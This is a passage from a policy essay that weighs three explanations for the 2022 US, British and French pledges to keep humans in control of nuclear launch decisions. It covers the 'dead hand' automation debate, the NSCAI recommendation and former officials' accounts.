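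This history also raises a difficulty for the view that the statements recorded existing practice. The need for human control was evident in 1979, and the practice was in place soon afterwards. The governments could have published the same sentence at any review conference since, including the one in 2015, or in any earlier posture review. The 2022 conference was the first in seven years, which helps to explain why they published a list of practices that summer, but not why the list included human control.

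## View two: the statements set the three states apart from Russia

On a second view, the three governments made the promise for diplomatic reasons. Russia had made nuclear threats while it was invading Ukraine, and in August 2022 all five nuclear-weapon States had to account for themselves at a conference with almost every other government. The United States, Britain and France wanted the conference to judge them separately from Russia. They also needed something to offer the states without nuclear weapons, which wanted disarmament but were not going to get it that summer. A promise of human control helped with both problems and did not require them to give up any warheads.

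### A January text and a February war

On 3 January 2022 the five leaders, including Vladimir Putin, called avoiding war with one another and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". In *The Nuclear Responsibilities Primer*, a study for the London think tank BASIC, Spilman, Cervasio and colleagues (2024) cite that line as a sign of how much nuclear diplomacy had come to focus on the idea of responsibility.

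After the invasion this text became awkward for the four signatories other than Russia. Some governments still value it. Dee (2025), in *Nuclear responsibilities and the NPT*, another BASIC study, found that three years later the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states that promotes practical steps towards disarmament, was telling the nuclear-weapon States to abide by it. If France, the United Kingdom and the United States had dropped the statement, they would have seemed to take back the line that a nuclear war must never be fought, but if they had kept repeating it alongside Russia, they would have been vouching for a government that was making nuclear threats. In their working paper they reaffirmed the statement without Russia, accused Russia of departing from it, and listed practices to show that they had kept to it. On this reading, the promise of human control in item vii is part of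 that demonstration.

The three states also had to condemn Russia's threats without condemning nuclear deterrence, which itself depends on a threat. They did this by rejecting threats made to coerce or blackmail, but not those meant to deter.

Many other states would not set the three apart from Russia in this way. At their first meeting, in June 2022, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons condemned "any and all nuclear threats, whether they be explicit or implicit", whatever the circumstances. That covers Putin's threats, but arguably also the implicit threat posed by American, British and French nuclear-armed submarines on patrol.

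The quotation comes from ICAN's *10th NPT Review Conference* (2022), a July briefing in which the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons suggested points for governments to raise in New York. The campaign wanted them to repeat the condemnation of all threats and to condemn the growth of nuclear arsenals as a violation of Article VI, the treaty's disarmament article. It gave three examples of that growth: China, Russia and the United Kingdom, which in March 2021 had raised its warhead ceiling by 40 per cent to 260. Britain therefore risked being condemned alongside Russia, and had a particular reason to prefer a standard by which the two looked different.

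### What other states had asked for

Two working papers give a good idea of what states without nuclear weapons wanted done about nuclear risk. The sponsors revised both during the conference, but the document numbers show that the sponsors submitted the first versions before the three governments submitted theirs.

Thirty-one states, including NATO members such as Canada, Germany and Norway, backed the August version of the Stockholm Initiative's *A nuclear risk reduction package* (2022). They wanted the conference to adopt its declarations, commitments and follow-up arrangements together. Under the package, the five nuclear-weapon States would hold regular talks on risk, perhaps in a working group, and take other states' views into account. Suggested topics included lower readiness, crisis hotlines, joint data centres and giving up certain categories of weapon.

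Another suggested topic was how to stop new technologies, "notably in the digital realm (cyber, artificial intelligence, machine learning)", from creating or worsening nuclear risks. The sponsors added that some technologies might reduce risk, and asked for more research. Unlike the three governments, they named AI, but they proposed talks about it rather than a rule. They did not ask for limits on AI in command systems or for a person to stay in the process.

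Austria and others' *Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (2022) is more demanding. Its 17 sponsors, who included Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, wrote that automation had "further heightened the potential for error and fast-tracked escalation". They listed the growing automation of weapon systems and the vulnerability of command and early-warning systems to cyberattack among the causes of nuclear risk. They thought luck, rather than control procedures, had "saved the day" in several past false alarms and accidents, whereas the American senators had concluded in 1980 that the system worked.

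Although the sponsors listed automation among the dangers, they did not ask for human control or even for limits on automation. They wanted states to protect command systems from cyber threats, and otherwise asked mainly for smaller arsenals, more published information and an end to plans for early launch. They took much of this list from a UN working group's 2016 report, which may explain the omission.

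Austria and its co-sponsors demanded an end to early launch to remove the time pressure behind the same danger. If no government plans to fire before incoming warheads land, no leader needs an answer within minutes, and there is much less reason to leave the assessment of an attack to a machine. The three governments promised to keep people in the process however little time there was, and in October the Pentagon kept launch under attack as an option.

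Campaigners at ICAN asked governments to express concern that advances in AI and cyber operations were making nuclear use more likely. But their summary of the ban-treaty meeting includes no proposal on human control or on technology in command systems. This is not surprising, because states that want to abolish nuclear weapons have little reason to specify who should control them, and asking for such a rule could sound like accepting the weapons. Austria and its co-sponsors were worried enough about this to write that supporting their safety measures "does not imply support for any possession or use of nuclear weapons".

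The table sets some of the requests beside the nearest thing in the three governments' paper.

| Request | Who made it | What the three governments offered |
|---|---|---|
| An end to launch on warning and high alert | Austria and others | Enough time for leaders to decide in a crisis |
| An acknowledgement that it is in humanity's interest never to use nuclear weapons again | Stockholm Initiative | An "aspiration" to preserve the record of non-use |
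| Legally binding assurances for states without nuclear weapons | Both groups | Their existing national assurances |
| Crisis hotlines and joint data centres | Stockholm Initiative | Work on secure channels between capitals |
| Regular standard reports on warheads and alert status | Austria and others | Openness about policy, doctrine and budgets |
| Work on nuclear risks from AI and cyber tools | Stockholm Initiative | Nothing |
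| No request | Nobody | Human control |

Most of what the three states offered is a weaker version of something that others wanted. The list as a whole therefore looks like a reply to those others, which supports the diplomatic view of it. Human control, however, is one of the few items that neither group had requested.

### Who claims responsibility, and for what

BASIC, which published both studies of this language, is not neutral. It promotes its own "nuclear responsibilities approach" to governments, and Dee wrote her paper for a workshop that the British Foreign Office hosted in September 2025. The studies are still useful because they record who used the word "responsible" and for what purpose.

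Spilman and colleagues collected the public statements that states made at the treaty's conferences and preparatory meetings between 2000 and 2023. They found four uses of the language of responsibility, and all four occur in the three governments' paper:

- Blame for something done. The three governments accuse Russia of "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric and behaviour".
- A duty. They say that they "continue to shoulder" their responsibilities as nuclear-weapon States.
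- An identity. They recognise a charge to be "responsible custodians" of nuclear weapons.
- A manner of acting. They call the items on their list "responsible practices".

Human control belongs under the last heading, but it also helps to support the claim to an identity. Roughly, the reasoning is that a government that keeps people in charge, avoids threats and explains its doctrine is handling its weapons responsibly, and is therefore a responsible owner. If other states accept that conclusion, the discussion moves from why these governments still have nuclear weapons to how well they look after them, where almost any government would have compared favourably with Russia in 2022.

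According to Dee, the three governments first called Russia's nuclear threats "irresponsible rhetoric" at the 2022 conference. They repeated the phrase at the preparatory meetings of 2023 and 2024, and other states, especially NATO allies, then adopted it. She counted 330 uses of "responsible", "irresponsible" and related nouns at the 2025 meeting. Of these, 34 were "irresponsible", and all but a handful of those were about Russia.

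This is probably the best evidence for the diplomatic view, because the three governments published their promise of human control in the same conference paper in which they were establishing that label. But the promise did not spread with the label. Dee describes thirteen prominent subjects on which states used the language of responsibility in 2025, from test-ban ratification to export controls, and human control is not one of them.

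In 2025 Russia's representatives rejected the label as part of "a blatant campaign to demonise Russia" and said that Russia's warnings to the West were "fully in line with the logic of deterrence". The second point has some force. Dee also observes that nuclear-weapon States use rhetoric to warn and deter, so what counts as irresponsible is partly a matter of opinion. The three governments would answer that a threat meant to deter an invasion differs from one meant to protect an invasion in progress. That seems right, although a government making the second kind of threat will usually describe it as the first kind.

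Almost every state at these meetings uses the language of responsibility to its own advantage. In May 2022, three months into the war, Russia submitted a working paper that called nuclear disarmament "an area of shared responsibility". China often argues that the United States and Russia must lead the way on disarmament because they have the largest arsenals. Brazilian diplomats have called responsible possession of nuclear weapons an oxymoron. Yet four days after the date on the three governments' paper, Brazil submitted a paper on its naval nuclear propulsion programme in which it called itself a "responsible international actor".

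When states without nuclear weapons apply the word to the five, they usually mean a duty, above all the duty to disarm. Spilman and colleagues noticed that at the 2015 conference these states talked mostly about responsibilities that everyone shared, such as preventing nuclear use, but by the 2022 conference they put more weight on the "special" responsibilities of the nuclear-weapon States. The researchers think the change probably came from a worsening security environment and frustration at the lack of progress on Article VI.

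So the three governments were offering responsible practices to people who took responsibility to mean mainly disarmament, and many were not impressed. At the next year's meeting the New Agenda Coalition, which includes Brazil and Egypt, denied that "responsible nuclear deterrence" existed, and Egypt complained of "misleading claims of responsible possession". One diplomat told Dee in 2024 that the language of nuclear responsibilities was "our greatest bugbear" because it made divisions worse. If the three governments hoped to win over their critics this way, they mostly failed, though they did better with allies, who already agreed with them about Russia.

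British officials had some warning of this, because BASIC had advised them against calling Britain a "responsible nuclear weapon state", a phrase it said polarised people. The joint paper's title is consistent with that advice, since it applies "responsible" to practices rather than states, but the phrase "responsible custodians" in the first paragraph is not.

### The charge that risk reduction replaces disarmament

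Disarmament campaigners and many governments without nuclear weapons argue that governments unable to report progress on their disarmament promises present new lists of things they already do and ask for credit. The nuclear-weapon States owe progress under Article VI and made specific promises about it at earlier conferences. In its July briefing, ICAN lists promises that states had not kept, including ratification of the test-ban treaty, talks on a treaty to stop producing material for bombs, further American and Russian cuts, and lower readiness.

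ICAN does not make this last charge in the briefing, but Wan reported that many states at the conference had a similar worry. The commitment to human control is easy to criticize on these grounds because the three governments describe it as long-standing policy, so by their own account it changes nothing. It also sets no limit on warheads, so Britain could raise its ceiling again and still keep the promise.

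The three governments anticipated the charge and answered it in the paper. They write that work on strategic risk reduction "does not replace disarmament obligations", and that they see it as "a complementary and necessary step" to make nuclear conflict less likely and build trust. This is a good argument, because disarmament would take decades even if every government wanted it, and a nuclear war could start by mistake in the meantime. Supporters of disarmament have as much interest as anyone in preventing that.

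Their critics at the conference largely agreed with this. Austria and others also describe risk reduction as vital until elimination, and say that their own list is "not meant to replace obligations under the Treaty". The Stockholm Initiative calls risk reduction a "necessary interim measure". Both sides therefore deny, in nearly the same words, that risk reduction is a substitute for disarmament. Part of their disagreement is about how the two tasks are related.

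The Stockholm Initiative holds that risk reduction "is part of nuclear disarmament and can further advance it". The sponsors cite action 5 of the plan that the 2010 conference adopted, in which the nuclear-weapon States undertook in a single commitment to cut the global stockpile, reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their doctrines and reduce the risk of accidental use. On this reading, a government that reports only on safety has met only part of that commitment. The three governments treat risk reduction and disarmament as parallel tasks, so in their view progress on one has little bearing on what they must do on the other.

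The Stockholm wording has its own drawback, because a government could report a new hotline as progress on disarmament. The three governments' wording makes it harder for them to count human control as such progress, so in this respect they were more modest than their critics suggest.

The reply is weaker on the remaining point, the three governments' record. They could fairly say that they set no figures or dates for cuts because a Russia at war was in no position to negotiate them. That is a reasonable defence of the lack of a new American-Russian treaty, but it does less to explain the higher British ceiling, which Britain chose by itself almost a year before the invasion.

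People who accept the charge still hold a version of the diplomatic view. They agree that the governments wrote the list for the conference, but think the aim was to distract other states rather than reassure them.

### Why human control?

The diplomatic view explains well why the joint paper set out good practices in the week before the conference, why it criticizes Russia in its first paragraph, and why many of its items resemble what other states wanted. It explains much less well why human control is on the list.

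The three governments complained that Russia's leaders had threatened to use nuclear weapons. They did not accuse Russia of handing decisions to machines. Humans made the threats, and a Russian launch on Putin's order would have been under human political control in the full British sense. The items that respond to Russia's conduct are the rejection of nuclear blackmail, the wish to preserve the record of non-use and the offer of secure communications. Item vii, on human control, would have been equally true and relevant if Russia had not invaded Ukraine.

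The commitment to human control also does a poor job of setting the three states apart from Russia. Russia could have made the same promise without giving anything up, and nobody could have checked it. If the three governments wanted human control to separate responsible states from irresponsible ones, they needed to challenge Russia to match them, so that a refusal would look bad. They didn't do that in the joint paper. Britain had appealed to other nuclear states in June, but in an AI strategy that few treaty diplomats would have read. When ministers and ambassadors contrasted their own conduct with Russia's in August, they left human control out.

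The other two texts fit the diplomatic view only loosely, since the British ministry published its sentence in a document about military technology and the Pentagon published its own after the conference had ended. A defender could rightly say that governments also want to look responsible at other times and to people other than treaty delegates, but that broader explanation would fit nearly anything a government says publicly about nuclear weapons.

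A better defence is that item vii was there to fill out the list. Officials drawing up a page of responsible practices will ask their colleagues for anything true, reassuring and easy to commit to, and human control meets all three conditions. This would explain why the paper includes it and why nobody made speeches about it. I suspect something like this happened.

 

This view leaves open why the governments chose to cite human control. The two-person rule or coded locks would have served as well, and they are older and easier to describe. But by 2022, states without nuclear weapons were writing about automation and artificial intelligence in their own proposals. The three governments knew of the Stockholm Initiative's work, since their paper mentions its proposals "with interest".

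## View three: the statements responded to artificial intelligence

On the third view, the promises of 2022 came out of an argument about whether machines should control nuclear weapons. A government has little reason to promise human control until somebody proposes automating it. In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists suggested in an article that the United States might need a system able to order nuclear retaliation by itself. In 2021 an official commission advised Washington to declare publicly that only humans would authorise nuclear use. Meanwhile the Pentagon was replacing its old command systems and looking for places to use artificial intelligence. This would explain why a rule that officials could have published in 1981 or 2015 did not appear until 2022.

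### Replacing a Cold War system

Much of the American nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) dates from the Cold War. By September 2019 the Pentagon was starting to replace it at a cost of many billions of dollars, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). The work continues, and in August 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, spoke of a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation (Salem, *STRATCOM*, 2026). The Pentagon is also replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

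Old equipment limits automation even without a policy, because engineers cannot easily add machine learning to a computer from the 1970s. Replacing it removes that limit, so designers must decide, for each component, how much of the work software will do and when an officer must confirm the result. A rule requiring human control costs least to adopt at this stage, before anyone has bought software that violates it. If American officials reasoned this way, 2022 was a sensible time to set the rule.

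In 2019, though, the Pentagon's work on AI was largely separate from its NC3 modernisation. Its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had no part in the NC3 programme. The center was starting with low-risk jobs, such as predicting helicopter engine failures and mapping natural disasters, and planned to move on to intelligence analysis and targeting the next year. By January 2026 the two subjects were linked, and *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, treated them as a single topic. The case that the 2022 statements responded to AI rests mostly on what officials expected AI to do in nuclear command.

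### What senior Americans had said

Pentagon leaders had been offering reassurance about AI for some years. In 2016 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, told an Air Force Association conference that all the department's efforts on autonomy and AI aimed to improve and speed up human control of forces, not to replace it. He added that nobody was trying to build "Skynet", the machine that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*. Work later vice-chaired the commission that recommended the public statement.

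That September General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said "I like the man in the loop", particularly for a nuclear mission. He was talking about whether the planned B-21 bomber should fly with a crew, according to *Air Force Wants to Keep Man in the Loop with B-21 Raider* (2016). His remark is evidence that the Air Force was reluctant to put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed aircraft. Although it sounds like the 2022 pledge, it has little to do with AI and no bearing on who assesses a warning.

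In September 2019, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nobody was keener to bring AI into the Pentagon, but that nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause". He called it "the ultimate human decision" and said that the technology was immature and needed a lot of time for testing.

In the same talk, Shanahan said he disliked the term "arms control" for AI, which he considered largely a commercial technology, and preferred to begin with international rules and norms. He also saw no sign that Russia and China tested their systems as rigorously as the United States. The public promise made three years later fits both opinions, because it binds nobody and rivals can be invited to match it.

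Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon's standard phrase for people working with AI had by then moved from human "in the loop" to human "on the loop", partly because some fields, such as cyber operations, need responses faster than a person can give. In October 2022 the Pentagon used the stricter phrase, "in the loop", for nuclear weapons. If the shift was as general as Breaking Defense suggested, this wording marked nuclear weapons as an exception to how the Pentagon was handling AI elsewhere, though the drafters may simply have chosen the phrase that more readers would know.

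### The proposal to automate the response

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), published on the defence website War on the Rocks, started the public argument. "Dead hand" is the nickname of Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching the remaining arsenal if an attack had wiped out the leadership. Curtis McGiffin later criticised the 2022 posture review for leaving adversaries too little to fear.

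Lowther and McGiffin argue that American leaders have less time to respond to a nuclear attack than they once did. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile, flying at around five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles are slower, but radar may miss them because they fly low and on winding routes. An enemy could use them first to knock out parts of the command system. If an enemy believes that American leaders can no longer detect an attack, decide on a response and direct it in time, a surprise attack may seem worthwhile.

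Lowther and McGiffin considered three other options and admitted that all had serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack and retiliate later, for instance by moving land-based missiles around by road and rail, though many Americans would die first and the country might lose its leaders. It could strike first whenever intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they had as little time to react as Washington and might prefer to negotiate.

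The fourth option was a command system based on AI. The President would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that this went well beyond Perimeter, which Soviet leaders were to activate only if they feared losing control of their forces. The American system would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat".

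The rest of the article is more cautious than its title. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that AI has often failed and that a program cannot learn nuclear war by playing it thousands of times, as it can with the board game Go. They said their main concern was the shrinking time and that they cared less which remedy the country chose.

Their scheme resembles Eisenhower's advance instructions to his commanders, except that a program, instead of a general, judges when the instructions apply. A President who had approved every response in advance could truthfully say that a human had authorised the launch, so a promise that only humans authorise nuclear use might permit this system. The American sentence of October 2022 would be much harder to reconcile with the scheme. That sentence requires a person in the loop for every critical action in "executing" the President's decision, and if he has decided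 in advance, everything the software does is part of executing it.

### The replies

Shanahan had read the article, and his immediate answer to the claim that America needed a dead hand was "No. We do not." *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summed up the proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". That summary is fair but leaves out the President's advance approval.

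The fullest reply, *Whither Skynet* (O'Brien 2019), appeared a month later on the same website and began by disputing the threat. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary missile, so American leaders would have more time, although its unpredictable path might keep them from knowing where it would land. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but can't reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Soviet submarines could already have fired cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War, and the United States had coped by spreading its leaders over several fixed and mobile sites. O'Brien is persuasive on the newer weapons, but he largely concedes the danger from cruise missiles and denies only that it has grown.

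His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that before and during a crisis an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and attack the satellites and networks that carry real data. A program that plays Go can always see every stone on the board, but a warning program might have to work out whether a lost signal meant an attack, a fault or a trick. O'Brien asked how a program designed to tolerate such gaps would solve the time problem any better than people do. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, later noted in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) that self-driving cars still crash although their makers have abundant data from real roads, and asked what the training data for nuclear war would be.

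O'Brien preferred cheaper remedies, such as more mobile command posts, sealed letters of instruction for submarine commanders on the British model, or restoring mid-air refuelling to the President's aircraft so that he could stay aloft longer. All of these give people more time or a better chance of surviving without handing the choice to software.

He did want AI in intelligence work, as "a decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself". His example was the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. In 1962 American intelligence photographed it loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. In the meantime, American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island. Software that linked such reports in time could have warned them. The two sides in 2019 agreed that AI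 could help detect and interpret a threat, but disagreed about whether it should ever act on the result.

### The commission's recommendation

Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to advise on AI and defence. A group of arms control experts urged the commission to keep humans in control of all decisions involving nuclear weapons. They also wanted automated "tripwires" in command systems that would block an escalatory move until a human approved it. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commission took up all their proposals in some form.

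The first of five recommendations in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, was for a clear public statement that decisions to authorise nuclear use "must only be made by humans, not by an AI-enabled or autonomous system". The commission wanted the Pentagon to include the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, and Washington to press Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states to make similar statements.

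The commission presented the rule as existing policy, citing a 2020 Pentagon handbook under which nuclear use requires the President's explicit authorisation. It thought that a statement would "cement and highlight" this policy, make rivals less afraid of a sudden AI-enabled attack, and encourage them to make the same pledge.

The commission admitted that nobody could verify such pledges. It defended them by comparing the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side protects itself in a way that leaves both worse off. Even if Washington and Moscow would both be safer without automated nuclear responses, each might automate its own for fear that the other already had. Public pledges could remove that motive if they gave each side enough confidence in the other. But a government that suspects a secret system will probably not believe a public denial of it.

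In a footnote, the commission gave another reason why pledges might fail. A government may automate because it trusts machines more than its own officers to carry out an order, and a rival's promise would not change that. Even if pledges failed, the commission thought, offering an agreement would draw attention to the "irresponsible and dangerous behavior" of other countries. The idea that a pledge on human control could make rivals look bad therefore appeared in an official American report in 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine.

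### How far the 2022 texts follow it

The Pentagon followed the commission's most specific recommendation. The next posture review included a public promise to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions, apparently the first in the series to do so. This is quite strong circumstantial evidence that the commission influenced the review, because few others had recommended putting such a sentence in it.

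The commission wanted to reserve the authorisation of nuclear use for humans. The Pentagon's sentence covers many more steps, before and after that decision, but sets a weaker requirement for each, since a person who shares a step with a program is still in the loop.

The American pledge omits the American commission's reference to AI and its appeal to Russia and China. The British pledge of June includes both, so it is closer to the commission's advice. This may be a coincidence, since there is no published evidence that British officials were following the commission.

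### Former officials who link the two

Two people who worked on these questions in the Biden administration have linked the American statement to AI. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Chris McGuire discussed the posture review directly after the commission's recommendation. He had worked for the commission and then at the White House, where in mid-2021 he suggested saying that the United States would not use AI for nuclear decisions. He recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would do that. He said it "slipped into the review almost because they had bigger fish to fry".

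Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council staff, remembers more enthusiasm. He said that the people who drafted the review, and the leaders who approved it, wanted to make sure it had language about AI. He also said that Britain and France adopted their versions later in the year, but their texts came before the American one. McGuire is the better source on how the sentence got into the review, and Vaddi himself said that McGuire had been more involved.

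McGuire was recalling events of about five years earlier and has some interest in claiming credit. Still, his story is easier to believe because it isn't very flattering to the policy, and both men say that the sentence was about AI. If he is right that the American idea dates from mid-2021, it is older than both the invasion and the joint working paper. But he dates only the idea, and the published sentence is broader than what he recalls suggesting. Neither man explained who changed it, or when.

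Vaddi also explained why official documents had left the subject out for so long. Nuclear specialists were worrying about how many warheads the country needed, late and expensive modernisation programmes, and the intentions of China and Russia. Most of them did not see what AI would change. This fits McGuire's account and suggests that only a modest version of the technological explanation is right. AI was probably not a leading concern of American nuclear policy in 2022, and one official with a good idea and little opposition is enough to explain the sentence on page 13.

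### Room for software around the decision

On this view, a second motive for the pledge was to make AI acceptable in warning, intelligence and planning. A rule that a human must make the decision bars AI from making it, but implies that AI may be used for other tasks.

In another footnote to the same recommendation, the commission said that AI should assist with early warning, detecting launches, and combining data from several sensors so that one faulty reading is not mistaken for an attack. McGuire said more bluntly in 2026 that people who summarise the advice as "no AI in NC3" are profoundly wrong, and that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex". He said that "pressing the button" must stay with the President.

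Vaddi described two ways decision support might help. Software could combine reports and detect an attack a few minutes sooner, which would give a President more time to choose between retaliating at once and riding out the attack. In a war already under way, it could show that other weapons had probably destroyed a target, so that he need not hit it again. The first use is easier to defend, because in the second the software shapes the options themselves, and a President with only minutes to decide would find it hard to question them.

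Commanders have since made the same case in public. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at Strategic Command, said that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). He also wanted a human decision in the loop because, he said, it would "maximize the adoption of these capabilities". Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* quotes him adding that it would help keep an edge over adversaries. Crews and members of Congress will presumably accept the software more readily if they know it cannot launch anything.

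Air Force and Space Force officers quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* expect AI to speed up decisions and help orders arrive quickly and securely. They insist that a machine alone will never decide on nuclear use, and that humans will always be in the loop, or "at least on the loop". For critical steps, the 2022 pledge does not allow humans to be only "on the loop".

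Correll has kept up Cotton's emphasis on technology. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that in 2026 he listed machine learning and AI among the things the whole department must adopt for an advantage in decisions and in war. He also said that autonomous systems need to be coordinated with human control.

How much AI the nuclear system already uses depends on what counts as AI. In January 2025, Breaking Defense called nuclear command and control "off-limits" to the Pentagon's experiments with AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* reports that simpler forms are already used in areas including early-warning sensors, and that decision-support tools may follow as confidence grows. Both can be true if Breaking Defense meant newer, more ambitious systems.

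The rules for deciding where to use AI are less developed than the promise to keep humans in control. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) discussed AI mainly as a way of giving leaders more time. But the United States had no known agreed guidance for assessing possible uses of AI, or for comparing them with other changes, including changes of doctrine, that might achieve as much. One such change would be to end plans for early launch, as Austria and its co-sponsors had asked in 2022.

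None of these commanders' statements dates from 2022, so they can't prove what the drafters wanted then. The commission's footnote is better evidence because it came first. The Pentagon's listing of "advanced decision support technology" on page 22 of the posture review itself is also better evidence.

The wording of the pledge does not fit this motive well, however. If officials had wanted only to allow AI in warning and planning, the commission's narrow formula would have served them better, because it did not restrict those steps. But the pledge also covers the actions that inform the President. Perhaps officials assumed that having an officer read the software's output would satisfy it. Or some of them may have worried that a machine could misinform the President as well as replace him.

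Shanahan's later summary of the field is closer to the narrow version. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, opens by describing a growing consensus that AI must never supplant human judgement in "the authorization or execution" of a launch, but does not mention informing the decision. McGuire went further. He expected that once nuclear weapons had already been used in a war, commanders would delegate decisions and AI might make some of them, "but not the initial one". He was guessing about wartime, not interpreting the text, but McGuire, the official who says he suggested the pledge, seems to have had the first launch in mind. The published sentence applies "in all cases" and covers ending a nuclear war as well as starting one.

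### Why only the British text names AI

The main difficulty with this view is that AI appears only in the British promise. If AI was the reason for the American sentence and item vii, the drafters did not mention it there.

The best explanation for this wording is that a rule about humans covers more than a rule about AI. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, the usual example of an automated nuclear response, without anything like modern AI. Vaddi said in the interview that the United States could long ago have fed a war plan into a computer and let it carry out the plan. A promise limited to AI would still allow that, and lawyers could argue for years about which programs count as AI. However, the commission had already solved this problem by writing "an AI-enabled or autonomous system", a phrase the 2022 drafters could have borrowed but did not.

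The joint paper may have left out AI because its text had to be agreed with France. According to Fayet, most French officials in the field regarded AI in deterrence as a "non-subject", and they would probably have resisted naming it. Britain had named it six weeks earlier, when it was writing alone. However, no published document shows that France objected, and this explanation doesn't apply to the posture review, which the Pentagon could write without French consent.

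The American omission of AI may have more to do with the Pentagon. McGuire described discomfort there about drawing red lines on automation anywhere beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons. If the statement had named AI, people might have asked what else AI may not do, and officials planning new decision-support software would not have welcomed that question. A requirement about humans put no direct limit on software, and it would also have been easier to get past colleagues who thought a pledge about AI was weird.

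These answers are plausible, but they conveniently treat missing evidence as something the theory predicts. They are most believable for the American sentence, because the commission's advice and McGuire's recollection independently support them. The British text's link to AI does not depend on these answers. The joint paper's link to AI is the weakest of the three. It rests on the American sentence, which shares its central words with item vii and which former officials trace to a recommendation about AI. If British or French officials wrote those words first, for the conference, most of the reason for connecting item vii with AI would disappear.

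## Where the explanations part, and what the years since 2022 show

The three explanations fit most of what happened in 2022, but they lead to different expectations about what the governments would do next. The table gives a rough summary of those expectations.

| Question | If they recorded existing practice | If they wanted to stand apart from Russia | If they were responding to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
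| Would they want other states to match the promise? | Not especially | They would challenge Russia and publicise a refusal | Yes, above all Russia and China |
| Would they tie it to AI later? | Only when somebody asked | No particular reason to | Yes |
| Would they vote with states without nuclear weapons on the subject? | Yes, if the text described what they already did | Yes, because approval was the aim | Only if the text left room for software |
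| Would new governments keep it? | Yes | Perhaps only while the quarrel with Russia lasted | Yes, as long as AI kept spreading |

What governments did later is weak evidence of why they acted in 2022. New officials reuse their predecessors' wording for new purposes. OpenAI also released ChatGPT about a month after the Pentagon published its posture review, which gave officials discussing automation a much stronger reason to mention AI than the drafters had in the summer of 2022.

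### Was the pledge meant to win matching promises?

Of the 2022 texts, only the British AI strategy asked other nuclear states to make the same promise. The United States took up the idea on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first of the intergovernmental summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). There the State Department published a political declaration on military AI, a set of non-binding rules that it hoped others would endorse. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quotes the line on nuclear weapons. The line repeats item vii but opens with "States should maintain human control and involvement", which turns the three governments' promise about themselves into a proposed rule for every state.

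The declaration's sentence on nuclear weapons was gone within nine months. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, summarises the November text in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). The summary covers international law, testing, bias and staff training but does not mention nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, confirms that the current version lacks the sentence.

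Kimball gives no reason for the cut, and the State Department doesn't seem to have published one. Most of the states whose support it wanted had no nuclear weapons, and some may not have wanted to endorse a text about "sovereign decisions" to use them. That can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea has no nuclear weapons either, and it hosted a summit the following year whose final text contains the same sentence. American officials may also have thought that the nuclear rule belonged in talks with the few states it affected. Whatever the reason, in 2023 they preferred more signatures on a text about military AI in general to fewer on one that included the nuclear rule.

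They had not given up on the rule, however. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, urged China and Russia to match it (Torode, 2024, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*). Fox News quotes him as saying "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI". He said the United States had made this commitment publicly with Britain and France and "would welcome a similar statement" from China and Russia. Dean's version is simpler than the one the three governments wrote. He described a promise about the decision itself, while item vii is mainly about the steps before and after a decision.

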